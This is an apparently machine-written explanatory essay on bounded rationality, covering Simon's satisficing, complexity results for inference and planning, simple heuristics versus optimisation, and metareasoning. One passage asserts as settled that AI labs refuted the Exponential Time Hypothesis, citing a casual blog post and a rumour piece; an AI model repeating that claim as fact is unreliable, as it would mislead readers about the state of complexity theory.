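# Bounded rationality and the comparison of large and small agents

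## Maximising utility in principle and in practice

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited computing power and information. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a replacement for "economic man", the imaginary person in economic theory who knows every option, foresees every consequence and always picks the best. People, companies and computer programs all fall short of this ideal, but they differ greatly in how much time, memory and computing power they have and in how well they use them.

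A more efficient agent can still achieve less than one with more resources. Suppose that agent A has 1,000 units of computing and gets one unit of result from every ten, while agent B has 50 units of computing and gets one unit of result from each. A achieves 100 units of result and B achieves 50. B is ten times as efficient, but A achieves twice as much because it has twenty times the resources. People disagree about what this implies about the two agents, and about whether results on real tasks are proportional to computing.

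Resources are whatever an agent uses to decide and act, including computing steps, time, memory, data, energy and money. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Computational Limits*, adds numerical accuracy, since computers cannot store real numbers exactly. Efficiency is how much an agent achieves with a given amount of resources. It depends on the task and the scale, so A's rate of one in ten at 1,000 units may not hold at 50. The standard measure of the result is expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

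### The ideal of perfect rationality

Take a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If an agent values every euro equally, the expected utility of the bet is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the figure drops to 0, so the agent should prefer the first bet. The same rule for any choice is:

a* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ p(xᵢ | a, e) · u(xᵢ)

Here a is an action open to the agent, and e is the evidence the agent has so far. The xᵢ are the possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. p(xᵢ | a, e) is the probability of outcome xᵢ given that evidence if the agent takes action a, and u(xᵢ) is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Σᵢ adds up the products of the two over all outcomes, and "arg max" gives the action with the largest total, a*.

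The case for this rule rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered preferences over prospects, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and set three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them, and its rankings never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
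- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a gamble between P and R to the same gamble between Q and R.

An agent that meets all three chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived them from preferences too, so p stands for the agent's own degrees of belief.

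Critics have attacked each axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for instance, describes the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of prospects as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. These disputes are about what coherent preferences look like, and the problem of computation would remain even if everyone accepted the axioms.

### The right answer, too late

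In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has acquired. Doing this at every instant is difficult because the agent needs time to list its actions, trace the outcomes of each, work out the probabilities and compare the expected utilities.

The time a search takes depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With thirty options at each step, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences of ten steps. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second needs nearly a week to check them all. For twenty steps, it needs about 11 trillion years. In a search of this kind, agent A's twentyfold advantage in computing would not let it look even one step further ahead, which is a reason to treat the opening sum only as an illustration.

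Beliefs give rise to the same explosion. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked what it would take to make sure that a person's beliefs do not contradict one another. For 140 logically independent beliefs, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* puts the number of cases at about 1.4 × 10⁴², and the time for an ultra-fast supercomputer at 20 billion years. (The entry describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

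Much of early artificial intelligence aimed at a weaker property, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Their example is a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their formal definitions describe an agent by what it does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far, and "still thinking" counts as doing nothing. The chess program therefore does nothing until its clock runs out, and it gets no credit for calculating correctly.

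The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued for working out what a system can do in principle before worrying about practice. Russell and Subramanian thought this was probably right for the field's early years. But they believed that programs designed this way and then sped up make poor starting points for agents that must act in time, though they admitted they had no proof.

Most deadlines are less strict than a chess clock. In an illustration from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent's best answer improves as it computes, but the penalty for delay grows. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time. If it continues past 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

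### Hardness results for inference and planning

Brute search is a poor method, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer one would close the gap for several of the tasks the formula involves. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with the problem's size.

The theory sorts problems into classes. P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a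 polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the task of determining whether a logical formula is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. Cherniak's consistency check is a problem of this type.

The first obstacle is computing the probabilities p in the formula. Programs often store probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it, with a table of probabilities for each. A medical network might link diseases to symptoms, and inference would then mean computing the probability of a disease from the symptoms a doctor has seen. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in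 Bayesian Networks*. In this encoding, a fair coin toss sets each variable of a logical formula to true or false, and further nodes compute the formula's truth from the tosses. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

Settling for an approximate probability does not remove the difficulty in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed ratio of the true probability, or within a fixed margin of it, for any margin below one half. At one half the task is trivial, because the answer 0.5 is never further off than that. Methods that use random sampling and need only be right with high probability cannot give these guarantees quickly either, unless such methods can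 solve every problem in NP quickly, which Huggins notes there is good reason to disbelieve.

Finding a good sequence of actions is harder still. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple notation for planning problems. A state is a list of conditions, each true or false. Actions are called operators, and each has preconditions that must hold before it works and postconditions that hold afterwards. Three toy blocks on a table need 12 conditions, such as "C is on A", and 18 operators, such as "move C from A to the table". The problem is to decide whether any sequence of operators leads from the starting state to the goal.

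Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, and its complete problems are the hardest in it. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, so even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. Planning is still in PSPACE because a program can determine whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. It tries each state as a possible midpoint and checks each half in the same way, reusing its memory. To show that nothing in PSPACE is harder, Bylander translated the steps of any computer with polynomial memory into planning operators, so a fast planner could be used to solve every problem in the class quickly. The result holds even if every operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions, the starting state is completely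 known, and actions never fail.

### What worst-case results leave open

All of this assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has yet proved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they do at 96% in late November 2026. Showing that a problem is NP-hard also does not show that it needs exponential time. Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability needs exponential time. Even a proof that P equals NP might be of little use to a working agent because, as Basu and Sabin point out, it need not supply an algorithm fast enough to use.

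A larger gap separates the theorems from practice. A worst-case result concerns methods that must succeed on every instance of a problem, including instances designed to be difficult. An agent meets only the instances in its surroundings, which may be much easier.

For inference, Dagum and Luby themselves found an exception in 1997. They considered the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's value can have as the variables it depends on change. If a symptom has probability 0.6 with a disease and 0.2 without it, the ratio is 3. When no such ratio in the network is too large, a randomised method approximates the wanted probability in polynomial time. The coin-toss construction relies on near-certain relationships, and Huggins concludes that determinism is the source of the difficulty.

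Some planning problems are also easy. With a slight change of notation, the toy blocks problem falls into a class that Bylander proved solvable in polynomial time. The planner puts every block on the table, then builds the goal from the bottom up. This plan may be longer than necessary, but other researchers had shown that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring the best plan. Bylander had also found that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. The boundary between easy and hard problems is still not fully known. He could not settle the exact difficulty of problems whose operators have one precondition and one postcondition, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) were still working on that case more than thirty years later in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

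*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites the many successful planning systems as evidence that planning is practical in a wide range of domains, and repeats Bylander's explanation that these systems exploit the particular structure of each domain. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), researchers usually judge planners on sets of benchmark problems, regardless of the worst case. If P and NP differ, no agent can apply the formula quickly and exactly to every problem it might meet, but experiments are needed to find out how close an agent can come on the problems it does meet.

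### Limits on computing and limits on information

Simon's original 1955 proposal named two things that real organisms lack: "access to information" and "computational capacities". The ideal treats them differently. It fully allows for missing information, because the agent takes the expectation over its own beliefs. As Russell and Subramanian put it, perfect rationality does not require omniscience. A perfectly rational poker player can lose to a hidden card without making a mistake.

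The ideal makes no allowance for computation the agent has not done. Savage gave the standard example in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it. A person must bet on a remote digit of π. Because the digit follows from the definition of π, the person already has all the information needed, and under the theory they must bet on the correct digit with certainty. To do so they would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

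Between agents A and B, twenty times as much computing is an advantage in a contest over digits of π, but it does not by itself reveal the card in an opponent's hand. A player with more computing may still draw better inferences from the way the opponent bets.

Some philosophers keep the ideal in spite of all this. They compare it to a physics problem without friction. Nobody expects to find a frictionless surface, but the simple model still shows how force and mass are related, and real agents can likewise be better or worse approximations to a perfect one. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, is one such idealisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records an objection: physicists put the friction back in later, whereas philosophers often treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. The objection applies here because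 advice to approximate the ideal leaves out how much time to spend on getting closer, and an agent that spends too long ends up like the chess program.

People who have tried to do better disagree on two questions. The first is how a limited agent should decide. It might follow simple rules, weigh the benefit of each further calculation against the time and computing it takes, or run the best program its machine can run, which is called bounded optimality. The second is how to compare agents whose limits differ. A has better total results than B, 100 to 50, but B gets ten times as much as A per unit of computing.

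## Simple rules and stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that a limited agent should set a standard, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it, instead of looking for the best option. He later named this satisficing. By September 2023, Google Scholar listed 23,991 citations of the paper, according to Giarlotta and Petralia.

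### Aspiration levels

Simon replaced the utilities in the expected utility formula with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The agent first picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. If it finds one, it does not need to know how likely each outcome is, because all of them are satisfactory.

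Stopping at good enough can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. A player who looks only for a clearly won position, and follows up only the moves that seem to lead to one, has far fewer lines to examine. Simon tried this on two positions and got the number below 100 in each. Two positions are little evidence, though, and Simon noted that the method depends on enough of the won positions in chess being recognisable as won.

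Satisficing also works when goals have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. They can satisfice by setting a minimum for each, without working out how much salary a better climate is worth, as they would have to do to maximise.

A fixed standard may be so high that no option meets it, or so low that nearly every option does. Simon therefore let the agent's aspiration level change. It rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily. When the agent has trouble finding any, the level falls until some option passes. The agent can also respond to failure by searching for options it had not considered, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on this search. He once gave friends and students a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could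 compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options.

Simon's main example is a person selling a house, who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. That last offer will average $15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who follows this rule and reaches the second day can expect $16,250 on average, so the seller should refuse anything below that on the first day. A seller who follows the whole plan can expect about $16,953.

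A seller who holds out for at least $15,000 on both of the first two days can expect $16,875, only $78 less than with the best strategy. Taking the first offer brings $15,000 on average. Holding out for $19,000 on both days brings about $15,855, so setting the minimum too high loses most of the gain over taking the first offer.

### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

Many economists have concluded from examples like this that satisficing is nothing new. Searching takes time and effort, and a sensible agent stops when the likely gain from one more search is worth less than the time and effort it would take. An aspiration level is then the solution to a larger maximising problem that takes these into account. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, boundedly rational agents are maximisers once all their constraints are spelled out. The view became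 popular in economics after George Stigler's 1961 work.

Simon anticipated much of this. He wrote that if an agent could measure both its pay-offs and the cost of finding new options in money, one could calculate how persistent it ought to be. In an appendix, he derived the best acceptance prices for the house-seller. He pointed out that a seller who has an acceptance price need only compare each offer with it, but that working out the best price requires practically complete information about the chances of every offer on every later day. Real sellers do not have this information. They start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust the price, "without ever making probability calculations".

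In the 1970s Simon described the disagreement using two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is right for the agent's goals and circumstances, however the agent arrived at it. It is procedurally rational if it results from suitable deliberation. The search-cost theory describes which choice would be right, but it does not provide a method that the seller could follow with what they know. Working out when to stop would itself require deliberation, which takes time and effort.

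The economist Milton Friedman had defended theories in which people act "as if" they were maximising, whether or not they do. Such a theory may be good enough for predicting house prices. For someone who has to build an agent or advise one, Simon's reply seems right, because nobody can follow a rule whose inputs are unavailable. But comparing two procedures still usually requires a broader criterion, as Simon accepted. The $15,000 rule, for example, is better than the $19,000 rule only in terms of expected sale price.

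### An organism that needs to find food

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, asks how little an organism needs in order to survive. The organism lives in a maze of branching paths and has to find food before it starves. Four quantities determine its chances:

- p is the share of branch points that have food, scattered at random.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point.
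- v is how many moves ahead the organism can see.
- H is how many moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings dᵛ new points into view at the edge of the organism's sight. Food that appears there is still v moves away, so the organism must spot it within H − v moves. The chance that it fails to do so is the chance that every point it sees in that time is empty:

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) · dᵛ)

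Simon took p = 1/10,000, d = 10, v = 3 and H − v = 100, so H is 103. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, and the chance that at least one has food is about 9.5%. (Simon's paper gives 8.8%, a small error.) Over 100 moves, the risk of starving is about one in 22,000, or one in 10,000 with Simon's figure. An organism with the same storage that could not see ahead would starve 99 times out of 100.

Extending sight reduces the risk far more than extending storage. Raising the search time by a third, from 100 moves to 133, cuts the risk to about one in 600,000. Raising sight by a third, from three moves to four, cuts it to about one in 10⁴³ if the search time stays at 100 moves. The effect of sight is larger because v enters the exponent as a power, whereas H enters it only as a multiplier.

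The formula also gives the exchange rate between the two. To keep the risk the same, the product (H − v) · dᵛ must stay the same. An organism that loses one step of sight therefore needs d times as many moves for its search, and its new storage must be d(H − v) + v − 1. With Simon's numbers, these combinations are equally safe:

| Moves of sight (v) | New points seen per move | Moves available for search | Storage needed (H) |
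|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 103 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

An agent that sees two moves ahead instead of three needs 899 more moves of storage, nearly ten times the original amount. If only two paths led from each point, seeing one move less would only double the search time. How much larger an agent must be to make up for poor sight therefore depends on how many paths lead from each point.

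Simon retold the model as a short story, "The Apple", which *Models of my life 3* reprints from his autobiography. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, with four or five glass doors at the end of each. He can see through five or six doors in a row, and now and then he spots a room with a table of food. At first Hugo eats whatever he finds and has most of the day to himself. Then he develops a taste for French bread and begins to walk past meals, so his search takes longer. In the formula, a higher aspiration level lowers p. With Simon's original numbers, accepting only half the tables raises the organism's risk of starving from one in 22,000 to about one in 150.

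Simon saw a link to evolution here. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) quotes his view that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough, that is, fitter than their losing competitors". Simon's 1956 organism could even meet several needs at once, such as food and water, with simple mechanisms and no common scale for comparing those needs.

The model leaves out the energy an animal uses to detect food. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) includes it. Its simulated animal wanders at random until food comes within its detection range and then heads straight for it, but a longer range raises the animal's metabolism. For an animal of 0.1 kg, each extra kilometre of range uses another 0.1 megajoules a day, more than half the energy in one morsel of its food. When the range is very short, a small increase shortens the animal's life, presumably because the animal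 uses more extra energy than it gets from the extra food it finds.

Noticing more food can harm a forager even when noticing takes no effort. *The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) describes a forager that walks at random and eats only some of the food it comes across, and that lives much longer than one that eats everything it meets. A forager that always eats often does so when nearly full, which wastes food it will need later, while one that overlooks most food tends to be hungry when it eats. The more storage the forager has, the smaller the share of food it should notice. This result is specific to a forager that cannot track its own hunger. One that could would do better to notice all the food and leave some for later.

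### When ignoring information improves predictions

Simon first regarded satisficing as a makeshift, used by people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules, or heuristics, can be more accurate than methods that use all the information, even for an agent with unlimited information and computing power. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe rationality as a fit between the structures of the mind and those of the environment, which they call ecological rationality. A rule is ecologically rational in the environments where it works, and a person needs a "toolbox" of such rules for different environments.

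Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton gave the main statistical argument in a 2009 paper, *Homo Heuristicus*. It rests on splitting the error of a prediction into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the true value, where the average is taken over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method can have little or no bias, but with few data it fits chance patterns in the sample and so has high variance. A rigid rule has more bias and less variance.

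Take two towns whose true average temperatures are 10° and 12°. An agent wants to estimate both averages but has only one reading from each town, and readings typically miss the average by 3°, which makes their variance 9. One method is to use each town's own reading. It has no bias, and its expected squared error is 9. Another is to ignore which town a reading came from and use the average of the two for both. This method is off by 1° on average in each town, so its squared bias is 1, but averaging two readings halves the variance to 4.5. Its total error is 5.5, well below 9. (There is no separate noise term because the agent is estimating averages and not the next reading.)

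With n readings from each town, the error is 9/n for the separate estimates and 1 + 4.5/n for the pooled one. At four readings per town, the pooled estimate still has a slightly smaller error, 2.13 compared with 2.25. At five, the separate estimates have the smaller error, 1.8 compared with 1.9, and at a hundred they are more than ten times as accurate. The advantage of ignoring information therefore depends on having little of it. More computing on the same readings would not change any of these figures.

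### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is the heuristic that Gigerenzer's group studied most. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows some yes-or-no facts about each, called cues, such as whether it is a state capital or has a top-division football team. Take-the-best ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the larger city in pairs of cities that differed on it. It then checks the cues in that order until it reaches one on which the two cities differ, and chooses the city that cue favors without using the remaining cues.

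Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a test of it in 1999. They collected 20 real data sets on subjects such as city populations, house prices and school drop-out rates, and turned each into a series of questions about which of two items scored higher. They split every data set at random, fitted each method to one half and tested it on the other. One rival was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. Another was tallying, which weights all cues equally and just counts them.

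| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best and predicted the new data worst, a pattern that high variance produces. The gap between the best and worst methods was small, at three percentage points, but take-the-best used less than a third of the cues.

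Regression is not a very demanding benchmark. Brighton later compared take-the-best with more flexible machine learning methods, including decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar known cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best often predicted better when the samples were small. They also tested a version that accounts for overlap between cues when ranking them. On the populations of German cities, this version fitted the known data better than the original but predicted new cases less well, so ignoring the overlaps seems to have helped.

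In some environments, take-the-best loses no accuracy by ignoring cues. Suppose the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so weighing all the cues always leads to the same choice as stopping at the first cue on which the options differ. Where many cues have similar weights, stopping early adds bias, and tallying suits the environment better.

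In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a rule with crude weights can predict well. To predict whether couples would call themselves happily married, he subtracted how often they fought from how often they had sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later research found that some simple rule predicts well for almost every standard data set, but no single simple rule does well on all of them. An agent with several simple rules therefore also needs information about which one to use.

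### Splitting money equally

The best-known test of simple rules outside psychology concerns investment. Classical portfolio theory shows how to divide money among assets for the best balance of return and risk, given their average returns and how they move together. An investor has to estimate these from past prices, which takes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simple alternative, called 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N assets, which requires no estimates.

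Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches in a 2009 paper, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*. They tested 14 optimising models, many designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors, on seven sets of monthly returns. For each model, they estimated the inputs from a window of past months, typically ten years, formed a portfolio for the next month, and then moved the window forward by a month. They scored the portfolios on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return fluctuates. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one. Turnover is the amount of trading.

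None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. For a data set of American industry sectors, the classical optimal portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.38 when it was calculated from the same returns it was tested on. When it was calculated only from earlier returns, the ratio dropped to 0.08, against 0.19 for 1/N. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the classical method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

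Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington disputed the lesson in their 2010 paper *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed optimisation's poor results on estimating future returns from short windows of recent ones. With longer histories, or with simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios usually did better than equal shares. Both papers are consistent with the example of the two towns. Optimising does worse than a simple rule when it treats noisy estimates as accurate, but it can do better with more data or sensible prior assumptions.

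### Down-weighting instead of ignoring

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love turned that last point into a general reply in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). In Bayesian inference, an agent starts with a prior, which is what it expects before seeing the data, and then uses the data to revise it. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to shift it. Parpart and colleagues built families of Bayesian models in which they could vary this strength. With no prior, the models reduce to ordinary regression. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, one family ends up making the same choices as tallying, and another the same choices as take-the-best. In the second family, the prior is an expectation that the cues do not overlap.

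The heuristics and regression are therefore opposite ends of one scale, and Parpart and colleagues tested the points in between on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. Models with a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all their simulations. They concluded that heuristics succeed because they contain roughly correct assumptions about the environment, and that discarding information is never the best policy if the agent can give it the right weight.

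The two towns show why, since the agent can accept part of the difference between their readings instead of ignoring it (pooling) or accepting all of it (separate estimates). With one reading per town, the best share to accept is about 18%, which gives an error of 5.3, compared with 5.5 for pooling and 9 for separate estimates. With five readings per town, the best share is 53%, and the error is 1.4, compared with 1.9 for pooling and 1.8 for separate estimates. Accepting the best share gives a lower error than either alternative at every sample size.

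But to calculate that weight, the agent needs to know how far apart the towns really are and how noisy the readings are, which it may not know. An agent with one reading per town that guesses 50% instead of 18% has an error of 5.9, which is worse than ignoring the difference. Parpart and colleagues say they set aside limits on computing in their analysis. Their result is about what the data support, and an agent that cannot find a suitable weight may still do best to ignore a cue. Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, similarly argues that the two schools belong in a single framework, in which the amount of computing required helps determine what is rational.

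### What this means for a large and a small agent

If a task has a fixed standard, satisficing limits the advantage of being larger. Simon's organism, which can see three moves ahead, survives 99.995% of the time, so a rival with a thousand times its storage could survive only slightly more often. Size matters more when "good enough" means better than a competitor, because the large agent's better performance then raises the standard that the small one must meet.

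In prediction, it matters whether the large agent has more data or only more computing power. Agent A may have twenty times the computing power of agent B, but if both see the same ten years of stock prices and A uses the extra power to fit the classical model, B will probably do better by splitting its money equally. Gigerenzer's side can fairly cite such cases as support, since A loses by using more of the information. Parpart and colleagues would reply that A lost because it chose poor weights. A could have used its computing power to test many priors on past data, including equal shares, and a larger machine can always run a smaller one's program. On either view, extra computing power doesn't help an agent that uses it to fit the noise more closely.

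An agent with more data can waste much of it and still make better estimates than an agent with less. Suppose B has one reading from each of the two towns and A has twenty from each, but A throws away nine readings in ten. A is left with two per town, and its separate estimates have an error of 4.5. B does worse, with an error of 5.5 if it pools its readings and 5.3 if it uses the best possible weight. Now suppose there are ten towns, five averaging 10° and five averaging 12°. A's error is still 4.5, but B can pool ten readings, so its error falls to 1.9. The more quantities an agent has to estimate, the more a good simple rule helps, and the less data a large rival can waste without losing its advantage.

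## The best program for a given machine

Simon's house-seller could not calculate the best moment to stop searching, because doing so needed information and effort that the seller did not have. Other researchers kept the aim of maximising expected utility but tried to take the effort of thinking into account. The statistician I. J. Good was one of the first to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, so real agents have an interest in reducing both.

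Good later separated two kinds of rationality. Type I is the ordinary ideal, which ignores the effort of thinking. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent that has to bet on a remote digit of π will guess if computing the digit would take more effort than the prize is worth. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* quotes the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 expressed a similar thought as a paradox. When deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In Good's terms, the guess is irrational only by the type I standard.

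### What a calculation is worth

A type II agent has to decide what to think about before acting, as well as what to do. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth the resources they use. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of treating metareasoning as an ordinary decision problem to a 1968 paper by Matheson, who borrowed from the theory of the value of information.

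The usual measure is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines along these lines:

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

Here c is a computation and b is what the agent currently believes. The improvement is how much better the agent can expect its decision to be if it runs c and then continues in the best way. The cost covers c and any computations that follow it. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best.

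Suppose a navigation program has to choose between two routes while the car waits. It has calculated that the motorway takes 30 minutes, but has only a rough estimate that the country road takes either 24 or 38 minutes, with equal probability. The country road averages 31 minutes, so without further computation the program should choose the motorway. If it first computes the country road's exact time, it will switch to that road when the answer is 24 minutes and otherwise keep to the motorway. The average journey is then ½ × 24 + ½ × 30 = 27 minutes, which saves 3 minutes. If the computation takes one minute, its net value is 2 minutes and the program should do it. If it takes five, its net value is −2 minutes and the car should leave at once. If the two possible times were 32 and 38 minutes, the computation would be worthless however fast it ran, because the program would choose the motorway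 either way.

In practice the value of a computation is hard to work out, because it depends on everything the agent might compute next. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, simplified the problem by treating each step of a search as if it were the last before acting. They wrote a program for the board game Othello that took search steps in order of estimated value. It scored positions in the same way as a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, but soundly beat that program while examining significantly fewer positions.

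Russell and Wefald also showed that their simplification does not always work. Suppose the country road has two stretches, each equally likely to take 13 or 23 minutes, and computing either one takes 15 seconds. If the first stretch turns out to be fast, the expected total is 13 + 18 = 31 minutes, which is still slower than the motorway's 30. One computation alone can never change the choice, so a program that looks only one computation ahead never starts computing. But a quarter of the time both stretches are fast, and the road takes 26 minutes, which saves four. Computing the first stretch, and the second only if the first is fast, therefore saves one minute of driving on average and takes an average of 22.5 seconds.

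### Quick methods and slow ones

How much a delay matters can also change which method an agent should use. In the 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz gave the example of a patient in intensive care. A program has to decide whether to give the patient a costly treatment, and the decision depends on the probability of a certain condition. Exact inference may take too long, but the program can estimate the probability by random sampling, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer it runs. A doctor has told the designers beforehand how quickly an answer loses its value while the patient waits, as a factor that falls from 1 towards 0. The estimate's net value is its value multiplied by this factor, and the program should stop when the net value peaks.

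Horvitz then added a quicker method that leaves the less important connections between symptoms and diseases out of the calculation. It does better than sampling early on and worse later. While the patient is fairly stable, sampling reaches a higher peak value. If the patient's oxygen drops, answers lose value faster, and the quicker method reaches the higher peak. Under severe time pressure, a stored rule that takes almost no computing may be better than both.

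A faster computer has the opposite effect to an emergency because it can do more computation before the answer loses much value. Two agents with the same patient and goal may therefore do best with different methods if one has more computing power.

### Deciding how long to decide

Choosing a method and a stopping time also takes time. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, describes the difficulty in the economist John Conlisk's notation, where P is the original problem. An agent that accounts for the effort of thinking about P solves a larger problem, F(P). But thinking about F(P) also takes effort, so it seems the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on without end. Das notes that researchers almost always ignore this regress and assume that F(P) is close enough.

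*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can choose an amount, or first choose a method for deciding on the amount, or first choose a method for choosing between those methods. Each level adds work, while the benefit of adding another soon shrinks. Trying to save effort therefore ends up requiring more of it, which may be the kind of paradox that Savage suspected.

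Horvitz accepted in a footnote that designers would have to use experiments or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on metareasoning. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* argues instead that a person faces several separate problems, such as how to act and how to deliberate, each with its own best answer. Nobody needs to solve the whole infinite series of these problems, and at the twelfth level the best answer is probably not to deliberate at all. The series therefore doesn't make rational action impossible, but this argument doesn't give an agent a way to find the best answer at any level.

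Russell and Subramanian objected to type II rationality on practical grounds. It requires the best possible deliberation for each decision, and finding that deliberation is often harder than making the decision. In chess, a type II agent would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best choice of move within the time limit. To identify those lines, it would already need to know much of what the search was meant to find out.

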